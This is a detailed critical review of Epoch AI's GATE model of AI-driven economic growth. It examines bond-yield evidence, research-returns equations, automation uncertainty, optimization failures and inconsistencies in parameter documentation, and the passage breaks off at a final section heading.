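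Chow and colleagues found that when real rates on inflation-linked bonds were higher in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, growth over the following decades was usually higher. Forecasts from 89 countries gave similar results. But the bond data cover only a few decades and ordinary growth rates, so they provide little evidence of how reliable the test would be for growth of 30%.

The theory also has exceptions. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. Chow and colleagues concede that if growth brings new goods, people may value an extra dollar as much as before and so have no reason to save less. For example, someone expecting a treatment for aging in 2040 might save more to afford it. Interest rates might also stay the same if people care only about how their consumption compares with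 everyone else's.

Recent evidence makes bond yields even harder to interpret. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bond yields at the time of 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around these releases and stayed lower for weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases that forecasters took as good news about AI progress, yet under the standard formula they would mean that investors had lowered their growth forecasts. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also doubt that lower growth forecasts are the full explanation.

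Maresca addresses this problem in a later paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In this model, people differ from one another, and AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. The formula above uses average consumption, but workers who expect to lose their jobs to AI don't expect to share in the average gain. They may therefore want more safe savings and be willing to lend to the government at a low rate, even when growth is fast.

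Low bond yields are therefore weaker evidence against rapid growth than they first appeared. They are still hard to reconcile with GATE's own assumptions, because its single household faces no risk and shares in all the growth. A market version of GATE with the same household would predict very high interest rates, which would conflict with low bond yields unless investors knew much less than the planner. A version with different kinds of households might fit bond yields, but it might also fit almost any forecast of growth.

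### Why the R&D wedge does so little

Epoch AI accounts for research spillovers with the R&D wedge, ξ (xi). The planner believes that each dollar of research is only as useful as 1/ξ of a dollar. Potlogea and Ho set ξ to 10 and found that the wedge barely changes investment in 2025.

The published equations suggest a simple reason for the small effect. In GATE, the yearly improvement in chips or algorithms depends on research spending I like this:

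- improvement = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ

H is how efficient the technology already is, θ (theta) and φ (phi) are constants, and λ (lambda) is 0.14 by default. With an exponent this small, doubling spending speeds up research by only 10%, and dividing spending by 10 multiplies the speed of progress by 10^(−0.14), or 0.72. A wedge (ξ) of 10 therefore makes the planner underestimate the value of research by 28%, rather than the 90% a reader might expect. For the planner to ignore 90% of the benefit, ξ would have to be about 14 million.

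The equation for the wedge in the GATE paper also appears to contain a misprint. It gives the benefit of an extra dollar of research as:

- θ × λ × H^(−φ) × (I/ξ)^(λ−1)

Because λ − 1 is negative, a larger ξ makes this expression larger. With a wedge of 10, the planner would value an extra dollar of research about seven times as much as before, which is the reverse of what Epoch AI intended. The correct derivative has an additional factor of 1/ξ, which brings the result back to 0.72. The equation in Epoch AI's online documentation also lacks this factor.

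The two documents also disagree about whether the wedge affects only the planner's beliefs. According to an appendix to the paper, it does. Research works better than the planner expected, but the planner never notices and sticks to its original plan for the whole simulation. Rational expectations rule out this kind of systematic error. The online documentation instead describes the wedge as making research less productive for society too. The table gives the first-year effect of each version, and of a planner who actually counts only a tenth of the benefit, assuming that the value of faster progress stays the same.

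| Version of the wedge, with ξ = 10 | Research spending | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Only the planner's beliefs are wrong (paper) | falls by 31% | falls by 5% |
| Research is also less productive (documentation) | falls by 31% | falls by 31% |
| Planner counts a tenth of the benefit | falls by 93% | falls by 31% |

On this arithmetic, Potlogea and Ho tested a much milder spillover problem than the number 10 implies. A stronger wedge would cut research spending almost to nothing, but it might still leave most of the $25 trillion in place, because the wedge doesn't apply to chips and slower research could even lead the planner to buy more of them. The drop in total investment would then depend on how much of it originally went to research.

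### What happens when the planner has doubts

The uncertainty add-on replaces perfect foresight with a list of possible ceilings on the share of tasks AI can ever do. The user gives each ceiling a probability. Every version of the automation function follows the same line until it reaches its ceiling, so the planner can't tell them apart in advance. When AI passes a ceiling, the planner rules it out and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

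Epoch AI's documentation gives an example in which the planner starts with a 50% chance that AI can do at most half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it can do at most 80%, and a 20% chance that it can do everything. The rule in the paper then gives:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling at 50% | Ceiling at 80% | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% to 80% | ruled out | 60% | 40% |
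| Over 80% | ruled out | ruled out | 100% |

In the middle row, the documentation gives 55% and 45% because it splits the discarded 50% equally between the two remaining cases. The paper's rule is the standard one. Passing the first ceiling gives no evidence about which of those two cases is more likely, so the odds between them should stay at three to two.

AI investment in 2025 fell from 24% of world output to about 15% in the run where Potlogea and Ho gave the planner even odds that AI would stop at 30% of tasks or automate all of them. That run also included the R&D wedge, but the wedge alone has so little effect that most of the drop must come from the uncertainty.

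Even when full automation has only a 50% chance of being possible, more than half of the spending remains, partly because GATE's adjustment costs rise steeply. If all the money went to chips, a cut in spending from 24% to 15% would mean that the planner values the last chip only about 30% less. The chips are also useful for automating the first 30% of tasks whatever happens. The planner can stop expanding if automation stalls, and it takes risks that most people would refuse.

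With the default settings, the planner puts the odds of full automation at 50% until AI can automate 30% of tasks, which takes a training run about 4,800 times the size of the starting one. The planner then immediately becomes certain of full automation. Real investors would learn more gradually, for example by watching whether robots improved or whether customers kept paying for AI after a trial.

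The add-on also leaves out uncertainty about how much compute automation takes, which is probably the most important uncertainty in 2025. All the versions begin to rise at the same threshold and along the same slope, so the planner still knows exactly when the next task will be automated. Epoch AI explains that the data would immediately rule out any version that departed from the true line too soon. This is correct once new automation has started, but the line is flat before the threshold, so a version with a threshold a thousand times higher would look identical throughout the years in which the planner invests its first trillions. Epoch AI itself calls the compute requirement highly uncertain, so adding this uncertainty would be a natural next step, and it could reduce early investment more than a ceiling does.

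Finally, GATE always simulates the highest ceiling on the list, whatever probabilities a user enters. If the planner's even odds are right, AI would stall at 30% of tasks in half of all possible futures, after the planner had spent trillions of dollars on chips, but the results never include those futures. To find the average growth that the planner should expect, a user would have to run the stalled case separately with the same early investment, then average the two results, weighted by their probabilities.

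## The objection that the model is too cautious about AI research

Greenblatt objected mainly to how GATE treats what AI could do for AI research. In the review that Epoch AI published, he asked how GATE handles falling returns to software research near its limits, how AI gets better at research as training runs grow, and whether AI could speed up chip factory construction. He also raised the possibility that very capable AI might bypass today's chip industry, for instance with nanotechnology. He thought GATE's assumptions on these questions were "effectively equivalent to ignoring superhuman performance", in both speed and quality.

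Greenblatt wasn't sure he had understood the paper on these points. The equations mostly match his reading, although one of the changes he wanted would probably slow the model down.

### How GATE models research

Epoch AI calculates the yearly growth of software efficiency with the research equation given earlier, multiplied by a term for the technology's limits:

- growth of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ × (log S_max − log S)/(log S_max − log S₀)

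S is software efficiency relative to early 2025, so its starting value S₀ is 1, and I is yearly spending on software research. The exponent φ is 0.32, so ideas get harder to find as software improves. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, the same spending produces less than half as much progress. The exponent λ is again 0.14. Epoch AI set θ so that the starting budget of $5 billion a year improves algorithms by 70% a year.

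The fraction at the end of the equation imposes the ceiling. It starts at 1 and falls to zero as efficiency, S, approaches S_max, which is 10,000 by default. A hundredfold gain covers half the orders of magnitude between 1 and 10,000, so it halves the speed of progress. The equation for chips has the same form, with the computing power a dollar buys in place of S.

| | Software | Chips |
|---|---|---|
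| Starting research budget | $5 billion a year | $100 billion a year |
| Starting progress | 70% a year | 27.5% a year |
| λ | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| φ | 0.32 | 0.077 |
| Largest possible gain | 10,000-fold | 100,000-fold |
| Yearly budget that keeps up the starting pace after a tenfold gain | $7.5 trillion | $1.7 trillion |

To keep algorithms improving at 70% a year after a tenfold gain, the planner would have to raise spending on software research to 1,500 times the starting budget, or about 7% of today's world output. Chip research needs only a 17-fold increase, so progress in GATE is much easier to sustain in chips than in algorithms.

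A commenter under Mowshowitz's post *On Not Feeling the AGI* defended this way of counting research. The commenter argued that the dollars stand for anything a lab devotes to improvement, including researchers' time and computing power, and that better software enlarges the economy, which can then pay for more research. GATE does work this way, but AI has to take over ordinary work and raise world output before research gets any more money. In a real lab, AI could help much more directly by doing research. GATE leaves this out, so if AI became ten times cheaper to run, $5 billion would still buy the same amount of research.

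### When research would speed itself up

Suppose that AI does all of a lab's research and the lab never gets another chip. If its algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research input I then grows in step with software efficiency S, and without the ceiling, the equation reduces to:

- growth of S = constant × S^(λ−φ)

Growth speeds up only if λ is larger than φ. Otherwise, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the lab's number of researchers.

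Whether GATE's defaults meet this condition depends on whether research input is measured in researchers or dollars. Epoch AI started with a λ of 0.4 for human researchers, based on the development of the chess program Stockfish, which had by far the best data. Studies of several kinds of software suggested a λ/φ of about 1.25, so Epoch AI set φ to 0.4/1.25, or 0.32. It then converted the input from researchers to dollars by multiplying λ by 0.35, which gives 0.14, because part of any extra money goes to higher salaries. The ratio is therefore 1.25 for researchers but 0.14/0.32, or 0.44, for dollars, the measure GATE uses.

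The conversion from spending to research labor is reasonable for people, because good researchers are scarce and a lab that doubles its payroll won't get twice as many of them. It makes much less sense for AIs that do research, since a lab can run twice as many copies on twice as many chips without raising anyone's pay. Epoch AI argues that counting spending instead of labor suits a future in which AI does more of the research. But λ stays the same throughout the simulation, so the discount for human salaries still applies when AI can do every task.

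Epoch AI's documentation also differs from the paper on parameter values. It lists λ/φ as 1.25 and λ as 0.14, which implies a φ of 0.112 instead of the paper's 0.32. The table shows how fast algorithms would improve under each version, as a percentage of the starting pace, if research input grew in step with efficiency.

| Version | λ/φ | After a 10-fold gain, no ceiling | After a 100-fold gain, no ceiling | After a 10-fold gain, default ceiling | After a 100-fold gain, default ceiling |
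|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars (paper) | 0.44 | 66% | 44% | 50% | 22% |
| Dollars (documentation) | 1.25 | 107% | 114% | 80% | 57% |
| Researchers | 1.25 | 120% | 145% | 90% | 72% |

With the default ceiling, progress slows from the beginning in all three versions, so replacing dollars with researchers would not be enough to satisfy Greenblatt. A user would also have to raise the ceiling.

AI forecasters call it a "software intelligence explosion" when AI systems rapidly improve themselves without needing many more chips or a booming economy. In a note to their essay, Potlogea and Ho say that such an explosion, as usually described, can't happen in GATE, because software efficiency could rise by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by roughly 1,000%. Under the paper's equation, even a single tenfold gain in software efficiency during the first year would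 take research spending of about eleven times current world output.

### Where the ceiling comes from

Epoch AI calls the limit on software efficiency highly speculative, and its three rough arguments for where that limit lies give very different results. The first uses the least computation that could train a good image classifier, which Epoch AI estimates is ten orders of magnitude below what a leading classifier used. The second uses the human brain, which performs about 10^24 operations in the first 30 years of life, twelve orders of magnitude fewer than Davidson's median estimate for training AI that can do everything people can. The third uses the improvement in algorithms since 2014, which is about four orders of magnitude, and Epoch AI thinks there is a better than even chance of another four.

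Epoch AI chose four orders of magnitude, the lowest of the three results. Even its own argument supports a higher number, because if a further four orders of magnitude are more likely than not, a middle estimate of the limit should be above four.

How much the ceiling matters depends on λ/φ. The software studies that Epoch AI cites estimate this ratio at 0.5 to 3, and Davidson's estimates average about 2. The next table shows the fastest pace that algorithmic progress would ever reach, as a multiple of its starting pace. It assumes that AI does all the research, that the number of AI researchers grows in step with efficiency, and that λ is 0.4.

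| λ/φ, counted in researchers | Ceiling of 10^4 | Ceiling of 10^8 | Ceiling of 10^12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 17 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 10 | 79 |

With Epoch AI's ratio of 1.25, algorithmic progress accelerates only mildly, even at the highest ceiling. The time algorithms take to double in efficiency starts at 16 months and never falls below about 11. With a ratio of 2 and the same ceiling, it would eventually fall to about one month. Both ratios are well inside the published range, so the evidence behind GATE is consistent with anything from steady progress to the kind of explosion that Greenblatt thinks the model should allow.

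### Whether chips limit better algorithms

These ratios include only one input to research, the number of researchers. AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and if a lab couldn't buy more, additional researchers would have to share the chips it had. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates how much this matters, using growth figures from an AI lab. Software efficiency grew at a rate of about 1.1, the number of researchers at 0.85, and computing power at 1.3. If the growth in researchers caused all the efficiency gains, the ratio is 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3, close to Epoch AI's figure.

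If computing power makes up two thirds of research input, ten times as many researchers with the same chips would provide only about 2.2 times as much input (10^(1/3)). The article concludes that this lowers the estimated returns to software research by a factor of about three, to below 1.

A threefold reduction would eliminate the acceleration in every row of the last table. The ratios would fall from 1.25, 2 and 3 to 0.42, 0.67 and 1, and algorithms would improve more slowly over time, whatever the ceiling. The 0.42 is close to GATE's 0.44, which is based on counting dollars. Epoch AI made its reduction because of salaries, which won't matter much when AIs do the research, but the result may be about right for a lab that is short of chips.

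A good reply is that more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute that many experiments need. A lab whose algorithms became ten times as efficient might be able to run ten times as many experiments on the same chips, and its research input would then rise tenfold after all. Whether it does depends on how many experiments have to be large. If ideas that work in small models often fail in big ones, labs have to keep testing near the size of their biggest training runs, which keep growing.

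Past data can't easily settle the question, because labs hired researchers and bought chips at the same time. The article instead proposes experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and seeing how much progress each team makes. It also suggests measuring how much of the apparent progress in software comes from better training data. Recent estimates of software progress are well above GATE's starting rate, but that alone wouldn't prove that AI is speeding up research, because labs have also had far more computing power to work with.

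Greenblatt himself noted that GATE divides computing power between training and inference, with no category for research experiments. He believed that labs were using more computing power for research than for either training or useful inference. Adding the category would make GATE more realistic but probably also more cautious, since experiments would take chips away from both current uses and a shortage of chips could slow research.

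The supply of chips is growing quickly, and GATE's planner spends trillions on expanding it. This matters because the case for a software explosion is weakest if chips are essential and their supply is fixed. With more chips, AI could speed up research a great deal over several years, even if it can't do so within months. GATE includes the growing supply of chips but not the AI researchers who would use them, so it also underestimates this slower acceleration.

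### AI that is better than people

GATE measures AI by how many people it would take to do the same work. If an AI system thinks ten times as fast as a person, it counts as ten digital workers. This is a fair approximation for work that is easy to divide, such as answering customers' emails. It works less well for research, where each result often determines what to try next, so one scientist working at ten times the normal speed may be worth more than ten working at normal speed.

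Better quality is even harder to express as a number of workers. A thousand ordinary chess players voting on each move would still lose to a good chess program. GATE's list of tasks contains only things people can already do. If an AI system could design a material that no human team would ever find, GATE could represent this only as more digital workers on existing tasks.

The same limit applies to physical production. In GATE, more capable AI never makes it easier to expand the stock of chips, so doubling the stock in a year carries the same premium before and after full automation. Greenblatt thought AI might change how fast companies can build chip factories. Another commenter under *On Not Feeling the AGI* went further, pointing out that a population of fruit flies can double its mass in one to three days, far faster than any economy grows. This shows that matter can copy itself that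 quickly, but it is little evidence that anyone could design a chip factory that does so in the next few decades. A milder version of the objection is easier to accept. If robots can build and equip a factory around the clock, the adjustment costs should at least fall somewhat, but GATE keeps them fixed.

Greenblatt also tried the website's preset for the 95th percentile, meant to represent unusually fast progress, and found it much less aggressive than his own median forecast. He was probably right that changing the settings wouldn't close the gap, because no setting lets AI do research or lowers the cost of building factories as AI improves.

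### What happens after full automation

One reader of Mowshowitz's post found it ironic that the post praised Epoch AI for taking advanced AI seriously, because the reader thought GATE played down AI's effects over the next decade or two. The reader's comment quoted Epoch AI's online documentation, which says that GATE probably makes poor predictions about the period close to and after full automation. Training in the model is useful mainly because it lets AI do more tasks, so it stops altogether once AI can do all of them. Epoch AI acknowledges that in reality there may be valuable tasks beyond human ability that would justify more training.

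Under GATE's equations, the planner should keep increasing training compute for a while after AI can do every task. With the full inference bonus, AI can do every task after a training run of 10^34 eFLOP, but the hardest task then needs 100,000 times its minimum inference compute. Each further tenfold increase in training cuts that task's inference compute by a factor of 100, until it reaches the minimum at a training run of 10^36.5 eFLOP. More training has no benefit in the model beyond that point, but a real lab with such a system would be unlikely to stop there if the next training run might produce a better scientist.

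The quoted passage only partly supports the reader's complaint. It concerns the years around full automation and later, but growth in the default run is already 23% in 2027, and almost nobody would say that a forecast that high plays down AI.

Once AI can do every task in GATE, the planner can produce labor as well as machines, and growth can stay high for as long as the planner can add both. Epoch AI notes that models which explain growth only through more labor and capital often predict that growth levels off after full automation, and it wants to find out whether this would still happen if AI also produced new ideas. In GATE, even this steady growth eventually fades. Heat limits physical computation and the model caps the efficiency of algorithms, so the number of digital workers stops rising, and additional machines then add less and less output. This might take longer than anyone would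 run the simulation, but it follows from leaving out every kind of technological progress except better chips and algorithms.

Another commenter didn't see the point of a growth model that assumes AI won't cause human extinction, since extinction would be so much worse than any other outcome. Someone replied that a simpler hypothetical case can still teach us things that are useful outside it. That seems right for the early stages of automation, but it is less reassuring about the later ones, when AI would be most powerful and GATE's results are least reliable anyway.

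### A world where only AI improves

GATE holds total factor productivity constant, so it leaves out even ordinary technological progress outside AI. If AI didn't exist, output in GATE would eventually grow only as fast as the population, or 0.25% a year, compared with about 3% in reality. The gap of almost three percentage points hardly matters next to growth of 23%, but over ten years it adds up to far more than the total effect Acemoglu expects from AI.

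AI's own contribution to science could be much larger. In an exchange reproduced in Mowshowitz's *On Not Feeling the AGI*, the policy researcher Samuel Hammond describes advanced AI as a large jump in productivity, after which the world economy catches up with its new potential. He sees no reason why growth couldn't reach 10% to 20% a year for a time once AI and robots are widespread. GATE's production function gives similar numbers. If AI doubled total factor productivity without adding any digital workers, output would double immediately and reach 2.9 times its original level once ordinary capital had caught up. Spread over ten years, that would be growth of 11% a year.

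Epoch AI says that economists have been especially interested in AI's effect on research, and admits that leaving it out may make its estimates too conservative. It did so because the effect can make growth accelerate without limit. If a richer economy pays for more research, and research makes the economy more productive, each doubling of output may take less time than the last. If the first doubling took 2.6 years and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 26 years, and consumption would become infinite. Epoch AI's method has to add up a household's welfare over many decades, which is hard to do if output becomes infinite partway through.

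Welfare would stay finite under GATE's default preferences, but the program would still have to calculate output, investment and computing power for every later year. Epoch AI thinks a model with this kind of growth would need limits on energy, heat and raw materials. GATE already has a simple ceiling on progress in chips and software. A similar ceiling on total factor productivity could keep output finite, although nobody knows how high it should be.

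Simply letting total factor productivity rise might exaggerate growth, because productivity would then improve equally fast for every product. One commenter quoted the economists Dietrich Vollrath and Ben Jones (not the Jones who worked with Tonetti) on this problem. Jones gives the example of an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine. Corn became so cheap that agriculture shrank from about half of US output to a couple of percent, and even very large productivity gains in farming now add little to growth. Vollrath likewise expects the Baumol effect to pull total productivity growth toward that of the slowest-improving products.

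The commenter concluded that GATE excludes such effects because it has only one consumer good. That goes too far, since GATE's tasks are complements and scarce ones already hold back output. Another commenter replied that progress doesn't have to be equal everywhere, only fast enough in whatever would otherwise become the bottleneck, and that people in farming societies could have used the first commenter's argument to rule out today's growth of 3%. Both commenters have a point, because AI that speeds up science would raise growth above GATE's figures, but by much less if most discoveries concern things that are already cheap.

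### Criticism from both sides

Potlogea and Ho advise against great confidence either for or against explosive growth, partly because GATE draws criticism from both sides.

Opposing criticisms don't make a model accurate, however, since both may be right about different parts of it. The two groups' objections to GATE also concern different periods, so they don't cancel out in any one year.

Almost any model could also attract criticism from both sides. If an analyst predicted 8% growth, economists would call the number absurdly high and some AI researchers would call it absurdly low, even if the analyst had picked it at random. Their disagreement would show how much opinions vary, but not whether the analyst's method was good.

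Potlogea and Ho's conclusion is nevertheless reasonable, mainly because it rejects only very confident views. They use "extreme skepticism" to mean something like a less than 1% chance that growth above 30% a year is possible by the end of the century, and "extreme optimism" to mean a more than 99% chance. Suppose someone thinks there is only a 5% chance that AI will eventually do nearly all work, including physical work, and a 50% chance that this would lead to explosive growth. That person should put the chance of explosive growth at 2.5% or more, which is too high to count as extreme skepticism. Benzell and Fradkin's odds of one in a thousand don't count as extreme either, because they apply only to 2027.

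This reasoning requires only some chance that AI will automate nearly everything and that investment can then multiply digital workers quickly. It doesn't depend on GATE's exact figures or on the fact that critics attack the model from both sides. An estimate more precise than "between 1% and 99%" would depend on questions whose answers are assumed in GATE's equations, such as whether AI researchers can make progress without many more chips and how soon robots can do the work that software can't.

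## Parameter ranges, presets and numerical errors

GATE has more than forty parameters, so two people who accept the same equations can get very different forecasts by choosing different values. The forecasts also depend on a program that searches for the planner's best plan and sometimes fails to find it.

### How the program finds a plan

GATE's equations are too complicated to solve with algebra, so Epoch AI uses gradient descent. The program starts with a guess for all 800 of the planner's choices, five for each of 160 years. It simulates the economy year by year and adds up the household's welfare. It then calculates how a slight change in each choice would affect that total, adjusts all 800 choices slightly to raise welfare, and repeats. It stops when further changes make almost no difference or when it reaches the maximum number of rounds.

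The model runs for 160 years, but the results cover only the first 80. The planner has no reason to invest in the final year because the model includes no later years that would benefit, and the extra decades keep this distortion out of the results. Epoch AI found that extending the horizon further changed almost nothing.

The yearly steps are harder to defend, because a year may be too long when the planner is multiplying the stock of chips. Epoch AI says that other step lengths give similar answers only if the steps are short enough. GATE's formula makes tripling the real stock in 2025 more than twice as costly in a single yearly step as when it is applied continuously.

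### Why it can stop at the wrong plan

Gradient descent is like climbing a hill in fog by always stepping upward. The climber will reach a peak, but there may be a higher one nearby.

GATE's automation function could cause this problem, because extra training compute automates nothing until the total reaches a threshold. If the initial guess never reached it, a little more training would only take chips away from inference and lower welfare. The program would then cut training to zero, even if a much larger increase would have raised welfare. This seems unlikely with the default settings, since the chips available at the start could reach the threshold in about 14 months if used only for training. The risk is greater when a user raises the compute requirement.

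Very high consumption causes a different problem. Suppose consumption has grown a thousandfold by year 40. With the default η of 1.45, a 1% cut in that year's consumption matters only 0.7% as much to the planner as a 1% cut in the first year. With an η of 6, the highest value Epoch AI permits, it matters less than a quadrillionth as much, so the program can get the later years wrong with almost no effect on the planner's total utility.

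Epoch AI built in two checks. One solves the model again with a much simpler plan, which uses a single set of choices for each stage of automation. The full plan could copy the simple one exactly, so if the simple plan gives higher welfare, the main search has failed. The other check changes the welfare formula so that extra consumption keeps more of its value at very high levels, then solves the model again. If the new plan is better even under the original formula, the original search failed because that formula is too flat at those levels. A plan can pass both checks without being the best one, and Epoch AI doesn't report how often runs fail them.

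The documentation for the original website warned that results become unreliable for some parameter values. Epoch AI advised users who got a surprising result to change the settings slightly and see whether the result changed a lot. The paper advises particular caution with ρ, η and the FLOP gap, and says the website will typically show a warning if the program fails to converge on a solution.

In the review that Epoch AI published, Greenblatt reported that one simulation never finished, although the paper says GATE delivers its results in real time. Other simulations were so slow, with no clear sign that anything was happening, that he first thought the website was broken.

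### What the permitted ranges allow

Epoch AI's paper gives a permitted range for each parameter that users can change. These are some of the most important:

| Parameter | Default | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute for full automation (eFLOP) | 10^36.5 | 10^33 to 10^41 |
| FLOP gap | 55% | 40% to 80% |
| Largest useful increase in inference | 10^5 | 10^3 to 10^7 |
| Orders of magnitude of inference that replace one of training | 2 | 1 to 4 |
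| Substitution parameter ρ | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 |
| Exponent for chip adjustment costs | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Largest gain in software efficiency | 10^4 | 50 to 10^8 |
| Discount rate | 5% | 3% to 7% |
| η | 1.45 | 1 to 6 |

In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Benzell entered the highest compute requirement the website would accept, 10^41 eFLOP, and still got growth of 10% in 2030. He called this the most pessimistic version of the model that Epoch AI allowed, but he mentioned changing only the compute requirement.

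Raising that requirement delays automation less than one might expect, because the FLOP gap is a percentage of the distance to full automation and so widens as the requirement rises. Increasing the requirement from 10^36.5 to 10^41 adds 4.5 orders of magnitude, but the threshold where new automation starts rises by only two.

We can roughly estimate the delay by assuming that the planner spends $25 trillion on chips every year, uses half of its effective compute for training, and keeps research budgets at their starting levels. The last row also uses the least favorable permitted settings for inference.

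| Compute for full automation | FLOP gap | Training run where new automation starts, as a multiple of the starting run | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^36.5 | 55% | 230 | 2026 |
| 10^36.5 | 40% | 9,600 | 2028 |
| 10^41 | 55% | 24,000 | 2028 |
| 10^41 | 40% | 4.8 million | 2033 |
| 10^41, weak inference | 40% | 270 million | 2041 |

The second row fits Fradkin's test, in which lowering the FLOP gap from 55% to 40% moved the growth surge from 2027 to 2028. Because GATE works in whole years, the true delay could be from a few months to almost two years. The third row fits Benzell's result. In that case AI would take over about 6.5% of the remaining tasks in 2030, which implies growth of roughly 12%. This method tends to overestimate. For the default run in 2027 it gives 34%, compared with 23% in the simulation.

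GATE's parameter ranges allow much more pessimistic results than Benzell's test suggests. A user who combines several slow settings can delay new automation until the 2040s.

### Can GATE show no takeoff?

Benzell also argued that a model should allow for no takeoff, even if its makers consider takeoff the most likely outcome. He similarly objected that GATE's assumptions guarantee a fall in workers' share of income, so the model can't be said to predict it.

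He is right about the main settings. The range for the compute requirement comes from Cotra's estimates of how much computation transformative AI would need, so choosing any value in it means assuming that some amount is enough. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that no amount of computation will let AI lay bricks can't express that view with any number between 10^33 and 10^41.

The uncertainty add-on offers a way around this, but Epoch AI's two descriptions of it conflict. The paper says that the planner's list of possible ceilings must include full automation. The current documentation says that a user can instead be certain of a lower ceiling, such as 80%.

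If the documentation is right, a user could set the ceiling at 25%, Benzell's rough figure for the share of work AI could take over without new machines. With the default ρ and free movement of workers, raising the share of automated tasks from 10% to 25% can increase output by at most 35% before ordinary capital expands, and by at most 59% afterward. Spread over 20 years, a 59% rise adds about 2.3% a year, which is too slow to count as a takeoff. GATE's equations can therefore describe a world in which AI has only ordinary effects. This scenario was hard to find on the website because it depended on an add-on that was off by default.

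### Presets and percentiles

The website also offered presets that set many parameters at once to their median, 5th percentile or 95th percentile values. Epoch AI thinks a parameter's true value has only a 5% chance of exceeding its 95th percentile value. The 95th percentile preset does not give the 95th percentile of growth.

Suppose growth depends on four equally important, independent parameters, and that higher values of all four mean faster growth. Each has a 5% chance of being above its 95th percentile, but they are unlikely to all be that high together. If uncertainty about each follows a bell curve and their effects add up, growth has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of exceeding the preset's result. With ten such parameters, the chance is about 1 in 10 million.

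The preset could also be too mild, because high parameter values don't always speed up growth. A high ρ weakens bottlenecks and speeds growth up, while a high compute requirement slows it down. If the preset uses high values of both, their effects partly cancel. Neither end of the FLOP gap's range is consistently optimistic, because a narrow gap delays the start of automation but speeds up the rest. The paper doesn't list the presets' values, so readers can't tell how Epoch AI handled this.

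This matters for Greenblatt's complaint that the 95th percentile preset was much less aggressive than his own median forecast. If Epoch AI chose the fast end of every parameter, the preset is far more extreme than a 95th percentile outcome, and his disagreement with the model is larger than it looks. If the preset mixes fast and slow settings, we can infer less from his comparison. He asked for presets closer to the views of people like him, as far as the model could represent them.

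### Sampling all the parameters together

A better method is to draw a random value for every parameter, run the model, and repeat this thousands of times. The results show how likely each growth rate is, given the modeler's uncertainty about the parameters. They also show which parameters matter most, and whether two of them matter mainly in combination, as ρ and the movement of workers do.

An interactive site for Davidson's takeoff model already has a page, *Monte Carlo analysis*, that samples the parameters according to Davidson's beliefs. It gives an 89% chance of full economic automation before 2100, and the site also has an analysis of which parameters matter most. In the fastest 1% of simulations, AI reaches full human-level ability by early 2025. This didn't happen, so anyone with the full set of runs could discard those that have proved wrong and see how the forecast for later years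 changes.

Nobody appears to have published a sensitivity analysis of GATE. Epoch AI says in its documentation that it plans to release one, and the paper encourages other researchers to try many combinations of settings.

Some of GATE's parameters have to change together. For example, the paper's value of θ gives the right initial rate of algorithmic progress only when λ is 0.14. Raising λ to 0.4 without changing θ would make algorithms improve by about 23,000% in the first year. The current documentation avoids this by having users set the initial growth rate instead of θ.

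Discarding every run that didn't finish would also make the forecast look more certain than it is. The program fails most often at extreme settings, so discarding those runs would remove many of the most extreme futures.

### Discrepancies in the published documents

The paper and the current documentation contradict each other, and sometimes themselves, on several points:

| Item | Paper | Current documentation | Could it affect results? |
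|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gain in software efficiency | 10^4 in a table, 10^5 in the text | 10^4 | Yes |
| Starting budget for software research | $5 billion in a table, $10 billion in the text | $5 billion | Yes, modestly |
| λ for software research | 0.0625 in a table, 0.14 in the text | 0.14 | Yes, if someone uses the table |
| φ for software research | 0.32 | 0.112 (implied) | Yes |
| φ for chip research | 0.077 | 0.027 (implied) | Yes |
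| FLOP gap | 55% in a table, 52% in the text | 55% | Yes |
| Planner's beliefs after AI passes the lowest ceiling | 60% and 40% | 55% and 45% | Only with the uncertainty add-on |
| Share of very fast investment lost to adjustment costs | 70% | 70% | No |

The values of φ probably matter most, because they determine how quickly research gets harder. A FLOP gap of 52% would also make a noticeable difference, since new automation would need a training run about twice as large. The planner's beliefs matter less, because once AI passes the first ceiling, a planner that follows the documentation's example only slightly overestimates the chance of full automation.

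The formula gives a loss of 27%, not the stated 70%, so Epoch AI seems to have mistakenly described the surviving share as the share lost.

Both documents also likely contain an error in the limit on chip efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that the best possible chip could perform 5×10^15 operations per joule with 4-bit numbers, or about 3×10^14 with the more precise 16-bit numbers. It calculates the limit from the 4-bit figure, but GATE's starting value comes from the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers, about 10^15 operations a second. Using 16-bit numbers throughout would lower the largest possible gain from 100,000-fold to about 10,000-fold, so chip progress would slow down sooner.

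Other mistakes affect only the presentation. The paper labels its table of chip research parameters as software. It also says that tasks become near-perfect complements when ρ is just below zero, but the elasticity of substitution is then close to 1. The documentation's equation for world output omits total factor productivity. Without it, the starting economy would produce a few hundred billion dollars a year instead of $110 trillion. An appendix to the paper still contains two drafting notes in square brackets. One is a suggestion to explain anything the program does to avoid local optima, but the published text never does so. A local optimum is a plan that no small change can improve, even though a better plan exists.

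A small error in a table can mislead someone who tries to rebuild the model. With the table's λ of 0.0625 and the paper's value of θ, algorithms would initially improve by only 12% a year instead of 70%. An Epoch AI researcher uses rebuilding the GATE website as one of the tasks for judging how close AI is to doing his job. A copy with this error could show growth that is too slow.

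## How the model was meant to be used and how it has been used

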